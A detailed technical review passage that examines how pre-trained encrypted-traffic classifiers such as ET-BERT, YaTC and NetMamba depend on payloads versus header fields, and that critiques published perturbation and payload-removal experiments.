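A model cannot learn to predict encrypted bytes from the surrounding bytes, because all 256 values are equally likely whatever the surrounding bytes are. The best possible prediction gives each value a probability of 1/256, so the loss averages $\log_2 256 = 8$ bits per byte, and training cannot lower it on new data. A large model can lower the loss on its training data by memorizing particular sequences, but this helps only if the same traffic appears again, as it sometimes does. Zhao and colleagues found that ET-BERT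 uses ISCXVPN2016, and probably CSTNET-TLS 1.3, for both pre-training and the labelled tasks. YaTC and NetMamba also reuse datasets for both stages. Zhao and colleagues conclude that reconstructing encrypted payloads makes little or no sense as a training task.

Training hides much more of the input from YaTC and NetMamba. In the versions that Liu and colleagues trained, YaTC had to reconstruct 75% of its patches and NetMamba 90% of its strides, the short runs of bytes that *NetMamba* (2024) uses as units. Three quarters of the positions in both models belong to the payload, so most of what they reconstruct is payload. Some of it is trivial to reconstruct because it is padding. In the CSTNET connection described earlier, the first five packets would fill 636 of YaTC's 1,200 payload positions, and the other 564 would be zeros. Reconstructing the zeros teaches the model where payloads end,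 which may help explain why YaTC can use payload length. Most of the other 636 bytes are ciphertext.

YaTC also measures its errors differently, treating bytes as numbers and minimizing the squared difference between the predicted and true values. When every byte value is equally likely, the prediction that minimizes this error on average is the mean, about 127. Liu and colleagues found that YaTC's reconstructions did mostly collapse to average values. Its mean squared error was 0.0777. If the bytes are scaled to run from 0 to 1, that is only slightly better than the error of about 0.084 from always predicting the middle of the range on random data.

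ET-BERT appeared to do much better, because it recovered many of the hidden units. Liu and colleagues trace this to its use of overlapping byte pairs as units. If the training program hides the middle unit of ab, bc and cd, the model can still take b from the end of ab and c from the start of cd. With 15% of units selected independently, both neighbours of a hidden unit are unselected $0.85^2 \approx 72\%$ of the time. The model can then recover the unit exactly by copying, whether the data is ciphertext or plain text. A falling pre-training loss therefore doesn't show that ET-BERT has found patterns in encrypted data.

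To test this explanation, Liu and colleagues built ByteBERT, which has the same architecture and training schedule as ET-BERT but uses single bytes as units. With frozen encoders, Macro-F1 on CSTNET rose from 11% to 49%. The overlap may not account for the whole gain, since the change also shrank the vocabulary from 65,536 units to 256, so the model saw many more examples of each. ByteBERT's predictions were correct mainly in the visible payload fields. Removing the ability to copy gave the model a better embedding, but that embedding probably draws more on the readable part of the payload.

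The claim that pre-training a model to reconstruct payload bytes makes it depend on payloads is partly an inference. The encoder has to keep information about those bytes to reconstruct them, so they influence the embedding whether or not they help to tell applications apart. Fine-tuning can reduce or strengthen that influence. One could test the claim directly by pre-training the same model with and without payloads and comparing how much each version later depends on them.

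Some recent models have more carefully chosen training targets. *SEROA* (2026) sorts protocol fields by how stable they are and trains the model to reconstruct only the stable ones, so that it does not use capacity on random content. *When Handshakes Go Dark* (2026) parses packets into protocol fields before hiding any, which lets the model learn, for example, how a record's type relates to its version and length. But its input still includes segments of packet contents, which can also be randomly selected for hiding. *Mean Masked Autoencoder with Flow-Mixing for Encrypted Traffic Classification* (2026) keeps the older layout, taking as many header bytes and as many payload bytes from each of five packets as YaTC does.

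### Hiding addresses and ports

Developers usually hide addresses and ports because a model can memorize which server belongs to which website, and the server may later change. When Wickramasinghe and colleagues put random values in these fields and retrained the models, average accuracy over two datasets fell from 0.96 to 0.51 for ET-BERT and from 0.90 to 0.62 for YaTC. Liu and colleagues found a similar effect with a per-flow split, where leaving the fields in raised YaTC's Macro-F1 on CSTNET from 74% to 93%.

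Wickramasinghe and colleagues observed that addresses and ports can overshadow other features and keep a model from learning anything else. Hiding them has the side effect of making the model rely more on the remaining bytes, most of which are payload.

The size of the shift depends on how developers hide the fields. ET-BERT's preprocessing removes them along with the rest of the Ethernet and IP headers. The first 128 bytes of a full packet contain 54 bytes of headers and 74 of payload, so the payload is 58% of the input. After the removal, only 16 header bytes remain and the window reaches further into the packet, so the payload fills 112 of the 128 bytes, or 88%. The preprocessing also removes the packet's length, one of the few useful clues.

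YaTC and NetMamba overwrite the values of addresses and ports but keep their positions, so the payload stays at 75% of the input. Addresses and ports take up 12 of the 40 bytes in basic IP and TCP headers, so with 240 bytes of payload, hiding them raises the payload's share of the filled positions only from 86% to 90%. For these models, losing the strongest clues matters much more than the change in proportions. The extreme case is the private dataset of Liu and colleagues, in which the payload is the whole input.

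The payload's larger share of the input does not prove that a model relies on it more. In tests by Wickramasinghe and colleagues with randomized addresses and ports, ET-BERT did as well on average without any payload as with it. One reason may be that several of the sampling methods still let the models match packets by sequence numbers and other session-specific header fields. When they used each model's original data preparation and randomized those fields as well as addresses, ports and server names, ET-BERT's accuracy fell from 0.91 to 0.59 and YaTC's from 0.93 to 0.68. Training is most likely to make a model rely on the payload when its developers have removed all of these header shortcuts and the payload still contains something readable.

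Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving headers intact during pre-training and deciding which fields to hide for each labelled task. This seems sensible, but developers then have to check what the remaining fields reveal in each task.

### Checking a dataset before training

Some of these problems can be detected before training. Wang and colleagues developed BiasSeeker, a procedure for finding fields that predict the label suspiciously well. It extracts every field that Tshark can parse from each packet, converts the values to numbers, and discards constant and trivial fields such as packet counters. It then scores and ranks the remaining fields, and a person reviews the top of the list to decide which are shortcuts.

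The score starts from mutual information, the quantity used earlier for pairs of bytes, here between a field $X$ and the label $Y$. Raw mutual information has a flaw. If every packet has a different value in some field, such as a checksum, then knowing the value identifies the packet and hence its label, even if the field is random. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) corrects for this by subtracting the amount expected by chance:

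$$\mathrm{AMI}(X,Y)=\frac{I(X;Y)-\mathbb{E}[I(X;Y)]}{\max\{H(X),H(Y)\}-\mathbb{E}[I(X;Y)]}$$

$I$ is the mutual information, $H$ is entropy, and $\mathbb{E}[I]$ is the average mutual information after randomly shuffling the labels. Suppose there are four packets, two from website A and two from website B. A field with a different value in each packet has 1 bit of mutual information with the label, which is the maximum. Shuffling the labels does not change that, so the expected value is also 1 bit and the AMI is 0. A field with one value for both A packets and another for both B packets also has 1 bit of mutual information. But a random shuffle preserves this match in a third of cases and reduces the mutual information to 0 in the rest, so the expected value is 1/3 of a bit and the AMI is $(1-\tfrac13)/(1-\tfrac13)=1$.

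Wang and colleagues applied the procedure to 19 public datasets of VPN, malware and application traffic. Addresses and ports consistently ranked near the top for all three types of traffic. For encrypted applications, TLS metadata from the payload, sequence numbers and timestamps also ranked high. The researchers say the server name leaks the label, as addresses and ports do, because labels often come directly from it.

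To see whether such fields affect a classifier, they hid them one group at a time in six datasets and measured the accuracy of NetMamba and a decision tree. These are NetMamba's results for the server name, in per cent:

| Dataset | Name intact | Name set to zero | Name randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrossNet2021 | 94.7 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| CSTNET-TLS 1.3 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 98.8 |
| ISCXVPN2016 | 88.5 | 88.6 | 89.8 |
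| SurfsharkVPN | 96.2 | 97.8 | 91.4 |
| USTC-TFC2016 | 98.0 | 98.4 | 98.0 |
| Ransomware | 39.1 | 37.9 | 41.4 |

Removing the addresses and ports consistently lowered accuracy, as Wang and colleagues write. They say the same of removing the server name, but that raised NetMamba's accuracy in five of the twelve comparisons and the decision tree's in three.

On CSTNET, hiding the name lowered NetMamba's accuracy by 0.1 to 0.3 points and the decision tree's by 0.5 to 0.7, even though the public files should have contained no name to hide. Differences of that size are therefore probably due to chance. The SurfsharkVPN results are noisier still, since each of the three runs had only about 150 test flows. Zeroing the name there raised accuracy by 1.6 points, while randomizing it lowered accuracy by 4.8. Both changes remove the same information, so the drop more likely comes from the random bytes,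 which Wang and colleagues say add noise. Only on CrossNet2021 did accuracy fall by more than a point for both models, whether the name was zeroed or randomized. In some connections, the name may also have been outside NetMamba's input, as it can be with YaTC.

BiasSeeker examines single packets, so it misses clues that span a whole flow, such as a characteristic sequence of payload lengths. It also examines one field at a time. Wang and colleagues argue that any field a model exploits must share some information with the label, but a model can exploit fields that are informative only in combination. For example, if a packet belongs to website A when two flags are equal and to website B when they differ, each flag alone can have zero mutual information with the label, even though the two together determine it.

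The formula can also understate the value of a field that perfectly predicts the label. Suppose two equally common websites each use two server names of their own equally often. The name always reveals the site, but its entropy is 2 bits and the label's is 1, so in a large sample the AMI is only about 0.5. A tool that scores parsed fields also reveals little about readable text in a protocol that Tshark does not recognize, and the session audit suggests that some older datasets may contain such text.

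Whether a high-scoring field is a shortcut also depends on the task. For example, the server name is a weaker clue for malware than for ordinary applications, because the malware's operators can change it. Wang and colleagues also check some fields by comparing their distributions on two networks. The distribution of TCP window size differed greatly between a fast, stable connection and a slow, lossy one (a divergence of 2.36), while that of packet length hardly changed (0.05). A field that shifts as much as window size did when only the network changes is risky to rely on. These checks can identify the clues in a dataset, but finding out which ones a model has learned to use requires experiments on the model.

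## Changing the payload and measuring the shift in the embedding

Beltiukov and colleagues directly tested what ET-BERT, YaTC, NetMamba and netFound respond to by altering the payload or one of several header fields and measuring how far the embeddings moved. They used the encoders as released, without fine-tuning. The test needs no labels, so they could use traffic from an internet backbone link, where nobody knows which application produced which flow.

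Changing the payload greatly shifted the embeddings of three of the four models. Beltiukov and colleagues concluded that the models have "a critical dependency on payload features for decision-making". But the recordings they cite contain no payloads, which changes how the measured shifts should be interpreted.

### How the test works

The test compares embeddings by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. For two embeddings $u$ and $v$,

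$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_k u_k v_k}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Some encoders give similar embeddings to all traffic, so a similarity of 0.9 means little by itself. Beltiukov and colleagues therefore estimated how similar different flows are to begin with, by averaging over a random set $S$ of pairs of flows:

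$$b=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(i,j)\in S}\cos(h_i,h_j)$$

Here $h_i$ is the embedding of flow $i$. If this baseline $b$ is close to 1, the embeddings of all flows point in nearly the same direction, which is called anisotropy.

They then picked a field $f$, such as the TCP window size, and replaced the tokens that hold it with random ones from the range the model accepts. They made the same kind of change in every flow. With $h_j^{\delta(f)}$ for the embedding of flow $j$ after the change, the average similarity between the old and new embeddings of $n$ flows is

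$$s_f=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\cos\!\left(h_j,\,h_j^{\delta(f)}\right)$$

If $s_f$ is close to 1, changing the field barely moves a flow's embedding. If $s_f$ is about equal to $b$, the change moves the embedding about as far as the typical distance between unrelated flows, and if $s_f$ is below $b$, it moves the embedding even farther.

This method changes the payload only at test time, so the encoders never trained on inputs altered in this way. Making the same change during training can give a different result. *Shortcut in Generalization* (2026) studies such train-test transformations with ET-BERT, YaTC and NetMamba.

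### The results

The models split packets into tokens differently, so the same field makes up a different share of each model's input. In netFound, for example, the sequence and acknowledgement numbers take up four of a packet's 18 tokens, or 22%. The table gives the similarity after each change, with the share of tokens affected in brackets.

| Change | YaTC | ET-BERT | NetMamba | netFound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
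| None: two different flows (baseline) | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Payload | 0.18 (75%) | 0.48 (100%) | 0.62 (75%) | 0.99 (33%) |
| Sequence and acknowledgement numbers | 0.61 (5%) | No tokens | 0.98 (5%) | 0.99 (22%) |
| TCP window size | 0.67 (2.5%) | No tokens | 0.99 (2.5%) | 0.99 (5%) |
| TCP flags | 0.86 (0.9%) | No tokens | 0.99 (0.9%) | 0.99 (5%) |
| IP total length | 0.88 (0.6%) | No tokens | 0.99 (0.6%) | 0.99 (5%) |
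| IP time to live (router limit) | 0.88 (0.6%) | No tokens | 0.99 (0.6%) | 0.98 (5%) |

Changing the payload shifted YaTC's embeddings the most, rotating them by about 80 degrees. NetMamba's similarity fell to 0.62, although any two of its embeddings normally have a similarity of 0.99. ET-BERT's similarity fell to 0.48, and netFound's barely changed.

In their results, Beltiukov and colleagues describe the effect as present in "almost all models". In their conclusion, they attribute it to all of them, which netFound's 0.99 contradicts. They went further in the slides for their conference talk, where they expressed surprise that the embeddings respond to encrypted payload and added, "Models rely on payload memorization!" This would be an important finding, since ciphertext contains nothing worth memorizing, but it would require that the test changed some ciphertext.

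### The recordings contain no payloads

Beltiukov and colleagues ran the test on CAIDA data because they considered unfiltered backbone traffic more realistic than laboratory traffic. They cite CAIDA's *Anonymized Two-Way Traffic Packet Header Traces 100G (5 sec) sampler*, a set of five-second snapshots from November 2024. The sampler is part of a larger collection, *Anonymized Two-Way Traffic Packet Header Traces*, in which, according to CAIDA, "packets are truncated to remove all payload, retaining only header information". A TCP or UDP packet ends where its TCP or UDP header ends. CAIDA truncates the packets during capture, so it has no fuller version to give to researchers.

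(An appendix to the paper dates the data to 2023. CAIDA's previous series ended in January 2019 and the current one began in April 2024, so this is probably a slip. The reference itself gives November 2024.)

In describing the test, Beltiukov and colleagues do not mention the missing payloads. The consequences differ from model to model.

For YaTC and NetMamba, three quarters of the input would have been blank for every flow, and the "payload" change would have filled that area with noise. Each of the five packets would then have appeared to contain at least 240 bytes of payload instead of none. YaTC's large shift therefore cannot be a reaction to changed ciphertext. Some of it may be a reaction to payload length, which was the only thing YaTC could use in the ciphertext tests of Wickramasinghe and colleagues.

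The similarities of 0.18 and 0.62 may still be useful for estimating the effect of truncation. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so these values also describe the reverse change, in which zeros replace random-looking payloads. This is roughly what happens when an operator truncates a flow of large encrypted packets. By this estimate, truncation would turn YaTC's embedding by almost a right angle and move NetMamba's far outside its usual narrow range. Real flows would probably shift less, because many of their packets are short and already leave part of the input blank.

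Beltiukov and colleagues treat ET-BERT as a payload-only model, but such a model would have received no input from these recordings. Its embeddings would have been nearly identical for all flows, with a baseline close to 1. The reported baseline is 0.71, the lowest across ET-BERT's five datasets. The input must therefore have varied between flows, and only header bytes could have caused that variation.

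This fits the developers' account of ET-BERT's data preparation, which leaves most of the TCP header in place. *NetLexicon* (2026), another paper on encrypted web traffic, formats flows for ET-BERT as 64 bytes from each of five packets. If Beltiukov and colleagues used a similar format, most of what the model received from CAIDA's packets would have been sequence numbers, flags, window size and checksum. The researchers would have replaced these header fields when they changed "100%" of the model's tokens, so ET-BERT's 0.48 would measure its reaction to randomized headers.

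Two other results in the same paper support the same conclusion. One is the intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent directions the embeddings vary in. ET-BERT's was between 107 and 132 on all five datasets, while no other model's exceeded 12. Beltiukov and colleagues attribute this to the randomness of encrypted payloads, which takes many dimensions to represent. But the value for CAIDA was 108.67, almost the same as the 108.62 for a dataset of Android app traffic. Payloads cannot explain the CAIDA value, but checksums and random initial sequence numbers might.

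The other result comes from comparing the embeddings with standard flow statistics using centred kernel alignment, an index that is 0 when two representations have no structure in common and 1 when their structure is the same. ET-BERT's embeddings aligned best with the number of SYN flags, which mark the opening of a TCP connection (0.12), and next best with the initial window size (0.08). Both come from the TCP header, which is odd for a model that ignores headers, even though the alignment was weak and a model could pick up some of it indirectly, since packets with a SYN flag rarely have a payload.

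The 12 payload bytes that netFound takes from each packet were also missing. If its software skipped the empty positions, the change may have had no effect, and a similarity of 0.99 would be unsurprising. If random values did reach the encoder, they barely changed the embedding. The published share of 33% doesn't show which happened, because it follows from the input format whether or not a packet has a payload.

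### How large the shifts are

The other rows of the table do not have this problem, because CAIDA keeps the headers. They show that YaTC also reacts strongly to some header fields, which Beltiukov and colleagues point out themselves. To compare the fields, one can divide each shift by the typical distance between two flows:

$$r_f=\frac{1-s_f}{1-b}$$

For vectors scaled to length 1, $1-\cos$ is half the squared distance between them, so $r_f$ is a ratio of squared distances. At $r_f=1$, the changed flow is as far from its original as an average other flow. These are the values for YaTC, along with the shift per percentage point of tokens changed:

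| Field changed | Shift ($1-s_f$) | Relative to another flow ($r_f$) | Shift per point of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload | 0.82 | 6.3 | 0.011 |
| Sequence and acknowledgement numbers | 0.39 | 3.0 | 0.078 |
| TCP window size | 0.33 | 2.5 | 0.13 |
| TCP flags | 0.14 | 1.1 | 0.16 |
| IP total length | 0.12 | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| IP time to live | 0.12 | 0.9 | 0.20 |

Beltiukov and colleagues regard a model as stable if the similarity after a change is higher than the baseline. They report that this holds for most header changes, including some of YaTC's. This standard is generous, because YaTC's 0.88 for the time-to-live field passes against a baseline of 0.87 even though randomizing this one small field moved a flow's embedding nearly as far as swapping the flow for a different one. NetMamba's header results are 0.98 or 0.99 against a baseline of 0.99, so none of them is above the baseline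 at two decimal places.

Per token changed, the sequence and acknowledgement numbers moved YaTC's embedding about seven times as much as the payload did. This is evidence against YaTC responding mainly to payloads, but the comparison is only a rough check. Cosine similarity cannot fall below −1, so no shift can exceed 2. Because the payload makes up 75% of the tokens, its shift can be at most $2/75\approx0.027$ per percentage point, which is well below the 0.078 for the sequence and acknowledgement numbers no matter how strongly YaTC responds to the payload. The last column also rises steadily as the fields get smaller, as expected if the first few changed tokens cause most of the shift and later ones add little.

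The published shares, 5% for sequence and acknowledgement numbers and 2.5% for the window size, are also in some doubt. These fields take up 8 and 2 of the 320 bytes that YaTC keeps per packet, or 2.5% and 0.6%. Perhaps the researchers counted larger units than bytes. Counting bytes would make the shift per point even larger for these two fields.

For NetMamba, the same calculation gives about 0.005 per point for the payload and 0.004 for the sequence and acknowledgement numbers, which is no real difference given the rounding. Changing the payload could shift its embedding a lot simply because the payload is most of its input. A fairer test would randomize equal numbers of header and payload tokens, at least for models with enough header tokens.

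YaTC's cosine similarity also depends unusually heavily on one of the embedding's 192 numbers. On the CAIDA data, this number contributes 0.21 of the average similarity of 0.87, while no single number contributes more than about 0.02 in the other three models. Reversing only the sign of YaTC's largest contributor would lower the similarity from 1 to about $1-2\cdot0.21=0.58$. Changing the sequence numbers or the window size lowers it less, to 0.61 and 0.67 respectively, so those shifts could come largely from this one number. It is unknown whether they do, but it would be easy to check.

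### Random tokens and real traffic

YaTC, NetMamba and ET-BERT all had payload similarities below their baselines. The embeddings of the altered flows were further from the originals than those of real flows usually are from each other, which suggests that the random tokens produced inputs unlike anything in the data. An encoder's output for such inputs may be weak evidence of how it handles ordinary traffic.

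ET-BERT shows this most clearly, because the change replaced its entire input. If the model processed random tokens like normal traffic, the changed flow would be about as similar to the original as an unrelated flow is, or about 0.71, but the measured similarity was 0.48. One likely reason is that ET-BERT's tokens are overlapping byte pairs, so each token normally starts with the last byte of the one before. Random neighboring tokens match this way only once in 256 times, so random replacement breaks a pattern found throughout ET-BERT's training data.

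The header changes have a milder version of the problem, since random sequence numbers jump about instead of counting upwards.

Using real ciphertext would have avoided most of this for YaTC and NetMamba, because replacing ciphertext with random bytes gives an input that could have come from a real connection. Any shift would then show that the embedding varies with arbitrary byte values, which is close to what the slides call memorization. The researchers could randomize only the ciphertext and, in a separate run, change only the visible payload fields to measure how much the embedding depends on readable content.

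### From embeddings to decisions

Even with suitable data, the test would not measure "decision-making", because the frozen encoders have no classification head and so make no decisions. How a shift in the embedding affects the label depends on which directions in the embedding the head uses.

Suppose an embedding has two numbers and a head uses only the first. If a change moves the embedding from (1, 0) to (1, 3), the cosine similarity drops to 0.32, but the label stays the same. If another head uses only the sign of the second number, moving from (10, 0.1) to (10, −0.1) reverses the label, even though the similarity is 0.9998. In general, a linear head with weights $w$ computes $w\cdot h$ from an embedding $h$, so a shift $d$ changes its score by $w\cdot d$. This change in score can be zero even when the shift is large, and a small shift can be enough to change the label.

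NetMamba's results suggest that small differences between embeddings matter in practice. All its embeddings point in nearly the same direction, so any information about the label must be in the small deviations. Beltiukov and colleagues kept the encoder unchanged, applied a transformation that removes correlations between the embedding dimensions, and trained a new linear classifier. The F1 score on the Android app data rose by 0.35. The information was already in the embeddings, but the component they all share had obscured it. Cosine similarity on the raw embeddings has the same weakness because the shared component dominates it.

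The similarity between netFound's embeddings stayed at 0.98 or 0.99 whatever the researchers changed, including the 22% of tokens that hold sequence and acknowledgement numbers. Because the embedding hardly changed when any packet bytes did, the payload result is weak evidence that netFound is robust to payload changes in particular.

netFound's embeddings do respond to some changes, however. In a separate experiment, Beltiukov and colleagues generated about 100 flows for each of several network conditions, varying the algorithm that controls the sending rate, the router's queue management, and the competing traffic. A linear classifier on netFound's frozen embeddings distinguished the original condition from one in which all three had changed, with an F1 of 0.97. The best of the other models, NetMamba, reached 0.62. Such changes show up mainly in packet timing, which netFound receives as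 separate input and which the perturbation test did not change. The most natural explanation for netFound's stability in that test is that its embeddings depend more on timing, direction and size than on the contents of individual fields.

Fine-tuning can also change what a model depends on, so all these results apply only to the frozen encoders.

### Later use of the framework

Beltiukov and colleagues published the test in the Datasets and Benchmarks Track of NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference. No independent group appears to have replicated it or published a critique. The code is public, so repeating the test on recordings with payloads should take little work. The researchers already had one such dataset, CIC-IDS2017, which contains ordinary and attack traffic with complete packets.

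Beltiukov, Guo and colleagues rewrote *netFound* (2023) after the perturbation test appeared. In the rewritten paper, they compare a new version of their model, which takes no payload, with five other models. They repeat their framework's measurements of embedding similarity, alignment with flow statistics and sensitivity to network conditions, but not the test that randomizes individual fields. The comparison again includes the CAIDA sampler.

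One repeated measurement changed between the two papers: ET-BERT's baseline on CAIDA rose from 0.71 to 0.87, although both used the publicly released model without modification. Its baselines on the Android app data and CIC-IDS2017 are unchanged. The cause is unclear, but a different selection of flows or different packet preparation could explain the rise. The change affects the payload result, because ET-BERT's shift of 0.52 is 1.8 times the typical squared distance between flows at a baseline of 0.71 and 4 times that distance at 0.87.

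TrafficFormer, which takes both headers and payloads, had the most varied embeddings of all the models, and Beltiukov and colleagues suggest that encrypted payload bytes may have added to the variety. But the CAIDA recordings have no payloads, so encrypted bytes cannot have made those embeddings more varied. TrafficFormer's embeddings were still more varied on CAIDA than on the Android app data, with an average similarity of 0.60 compared with 0.74.

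## Removing the payload and measuring classification

A more direct test of payload reliance is to alter or remove the payload and count how many flows a classifier still labels correctly, since a shift in an embedding may leave every label unchanged. Unlike the embedding test, this requires labelled traffic. It also requires recordings with payloads, which many researchers do not have. *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (2026) compares ways of evaluating classifiers on TLS and QUIC traffic. It omits ET-BERT and YaTC, which need packet bytes as input, because its records contain only packet sizes, directions and timing.

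An ordinary benchmark score cannot measure payload reliance, because it counts correct labels regardless of which bytes the model used. Suppose a header field and a payload field each identify the website in the same 90% of flows. A model that reads only the header field and a model that reads only the payload field would both score 90%. If the payloads were removed, the first model would still score 90%, but the second could only guess.

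Training a new model without payloads also does not fully establish which field the old model used. In this example, the new model would learn the header field and score 90% either way. A header-only score measures how well a model can do with headers. Subtracting it from the full score gives the accuracy the payload adds, which is zero here even though a model could also score 90% from the payload alone.

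*Shortcut in Generalization* treats a measured score as the result of three choices: what information the classifier receives, what the training and test data have in common, and whether researchers change the input during training, testing, or both. Published payload tests differ in all three.

### Early tests on Deep Packet

Researchers were removing payloads before most of today's pre-trained traffic models existed, but those experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Two groups worked with Deep Packet, a neural network that Lotfollahi and colleagues designed to label individual packets using up to 1,500 bytes of each.

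In *When Deep Learning May Not Be The Right Tool For Traffic Classification* (2021), Ismailaj, Camelo and Latré trained their own version of the network separately on five inputs: the full packet, the packet without its IP header, the payload alone, the headers with up to 500 bytes of payload, and the headers alone. The traffic came from the non-VPN part of the ISCX data. The network did about as well with the headers alone as with the full packet, or better, and it did worst with the payload alone. A much simpler model given only the port numbers and the transport protocol beat the network on most of the 16 applications, so the network had probably learned little more than which ports each application used.

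Deep Packet fills short payloads with zeros up to a fixed length, which makes the end of the payload easy to find. When Ismailaj and colleagues used random bytes instead, the payload-only network's performance fell sharply, by up to 90% for peer-to-peer traffic. A model given only the packet length did about as well as the payload-only network had with zeros. The network had apparently learned mostly how long the payloads were, even though much of this traffic was readable.

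*Explaining Deep Learning Models for Per-packet Encrypted Network Traffic Classification* (Garcia, Bartlett and colleagues, 2022) compared Deep Packet trained on 1,500 bytes with a version trained on the first 60. The shorter input raised the average F1 by 2% for traffic types and 4% for applications, and made the models 11 and 20 times smaller, respectively. The paper describes the 60-byte version as having no payload. But an IP header normally takes 20 bytes and a TCP header without options another 20, so up to 20 bytes of payload may have remained.

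The workshop experiments also gave headers an unfair advantage. Ismailaj and colleagues hid the IP addresses but not the ports or sequence numbers, and they split the data by packet, so packets from the same flow could appear in both the training and test data. A header-only model could therefore recognize a test packet's flow from its sequence number.

### Headers alone for ET-BERT and YaTC

Wickramasinghe and colleagues ran a header-only test on ET-BERT and YaTC with TLS 1.3 traffic. They used ten websites from each of two datasets, the same ones as in their ciphertext tests. They tried 12 ways of taking bytes from a connection and trained a new model for every condition. In the baseline, they randomized addresses and ports. In the header-only condition, they also removed the server name and replaced the payload with zeros, padded to a uniform length.

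ET-BERT's average accuracy was 0.63 both with and without the payload, while YaTC's fell from 0.60 to 0.57 without it. Wickramasinghe and colleagues concluded that ET-BERT relies entirely on headers to classify traffic, and YaTC mainly on them.

These averages cover only half of the results, however. They include the six methods that can take bytes from anywhere in a connection, but not the six that always begin at its start, where the readable handshake is. Averaging the two groups separately gives a different picture:

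| Dataset | Bytes taken from | ET-BERT, baseline | ET-BERT, headers only | YaTC, baseline | YaTC, headers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CipherSpectrum | Anywhere | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| CipherSpectrum | Start | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| CSTNET-TLS 1.3 | Anywhere | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| CSTNET-TLS 1.3 | Start | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

When the input begins at the start of the connection, removing the payload lowers YaTC's score by an average of 14 points across the two datasets, compared with 3 in the published figure. The published averages also come from the settings where headers have the greatest advantage. Methods that sample from anywhere in a connection can put pieces of the same connection in both the training and test data, and the header-only condition keeps the sequence numbers that link those pieces.

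The individual results vary even more. In one setting, the input is the first bytes of a flow, which here means one direction of a connection. Removing the payload in this setting lowered YaTC's accuracy on CipherSpectrum from 0.51 to 0.27. Randomizing only the server name lowered it to 0.43, so the name accounts for about a third of the loss. The rest could come from other readable handshake fields or from payload length. The test cannot separate these two because it removes the content, length and server name together. The IP header still contains the packet's original size, but YaTC would have to infer the payload length from that number rather than from where the payload ends in its image.

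ET-BERT did the opposite on CSTNET in the same setting, rising from 0.50 to 0.68 without the payload. Its input there is only 640 bytes. The server's first packet is often full-size, as in the example connection, and then the input consists of 54 bytes of headers and 586 bytes that are mostly ciphertext. The CSTNET experiments used only 4,000 sessions, so the model could easily have memorized meaningless bytes during training. Replacing the payload with zeros would prevent that. This explanation fits the results for ET-BERT with 128 bytes from each of five packets, an input that includes five sets of headers. Removing the payload made almost no difference in that case (0.57 against 0.58).

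ET-BERT evidently responded to the payload in the 640-byte setting, since its accuracy changed so much, but this response hurt its accuracy. A model can therefore depend on payload bytes that do not help it, and comparing scores reveals this only if the harm is large enough.

The most extreme result may be an artefact. With the first 1,600 bytes of a two-way CipherSpectrum connection, YaTC's score fell from 0.36 to 0.11, about what guessing would give. Wickramasinghe and colleagues padded payloads to a uniform length but do not state what it was. If it was close to the length of a full packet, the input would have contained little besides the client's request to connect, which looks much the same for every website. But YaTC's score fell only to 0.26 in a nearly identical setting, so the 0.11 could also be the result of a failed training run.

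Some of the accuracy that remains without payloads also comes from header shortcuts. Wickramasinghe and colleagues also tested both models after randomizing the session-specific and time-dependent header fields and the server name, while keeping the rest of the payload. Both models then averaged 0.49 over the same settings as the published averages. No condition removed both these header fields and the payload, so the experiments do not measure how much the payload would matter to a model without such shortcuts.

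Wickramasinghe and colleagues describe a payload-only condition that would keep the whole payload, including the visible fields, but their 348 published results do not include it either. *TrafficMoE* (2026), a different paper from Zhou and colleagues' *Traffic-MoE*, reports that its own model scored 75.65% with headers only and 45.12% with payloads only.

A model may score low on headers alone because it uses them poorly, even if they contain useful information. *ProtoTab* compares models on 41 CipherSpectrum websites with the payload and many identifying header fields removed. The best byte-based model reached a Macro-F1 of 62.56%, while XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, reached 71.2% from the same information arranged in a table of named fields.

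### Shuffling payloads packet by packet

Shuffling the payload bytes destroys their order but preserves the length. Liu and colleagues ran this test on CSTNET with their model AlignTraffic, which combines ByteBERT with a second encoder that learns how to group bytes. The model labels a flow from its first five packets. Liu and colleagues hid addresses and ports throughout. The server name could not affect the result because the public files lack the Client Hello.

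| Change to the payload | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 90.35% |
| Shuffled in the four later packets | 89.04% |
| Shuffled in the first packet | 61.14% |
| Shuffled in all five packets | 63.28% |
| Replaced with random bytes in all five packets | 60.63% |

Almost the entire loss comes from the first packet, which usually contains the server's reply. The visible fields of that packet are the only remaining explanation, since none of the changes affected length and shuffled ciphertext looks as random as the original.

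The later packets also have visible fields, mainly record headers, but shuffling their payloads lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points. Even that drop may be due to chance, because accuracy was two points higher when all five payloads were shuffled than when only the first was, although shuffling all five destroys more information. Liu and colleagues give no margins of error for these tests.

It is unclear why a few readable bytes would account for almost 30 points on 120 websites. Servers' replies differ, but many sites share a hosting company and probably the same settings. Another possible clue is the record length given in the header of the first encrypted record, because in many connections that record contains the server's certificate, whose size varies from site to site. This header typically starts about 130 bytes into the payload, so AlignTraffic could use it only if its input extends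 that far. Shuffling individual fields would show which ones matter, but Liu and colleagues shuffled whole payloads.

They also do not say whether they retrained AlignTraffic for each change. They describe the results as "unfrozen", meaning they fine-tuned the encoder on labelled data, but they could have done this once, with the original payloads, or separately for each row of the table. If they retrained the model each time, it can reach about 60% accuracy from headers and payload lengths, and the visible fields add the other 30 points. If they changed only the test flows, the drop shows how strongly the original model depends on those fields, but a model trained without them might recover part of the loss. Some of the drop could then also come from the scrambled handshakes, which the model had never encountered in training.

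Under either reading, AlignTraffic uses the payload much more than you would expect from the header-only averages for ET-BERT and YaTC. The two experiments do not conflict, because AlignTraffic always receives the start of the recorded flow, and YaTC also lost accuracy without the payload when its input began there.

### What the encoders learned before fine-tuning

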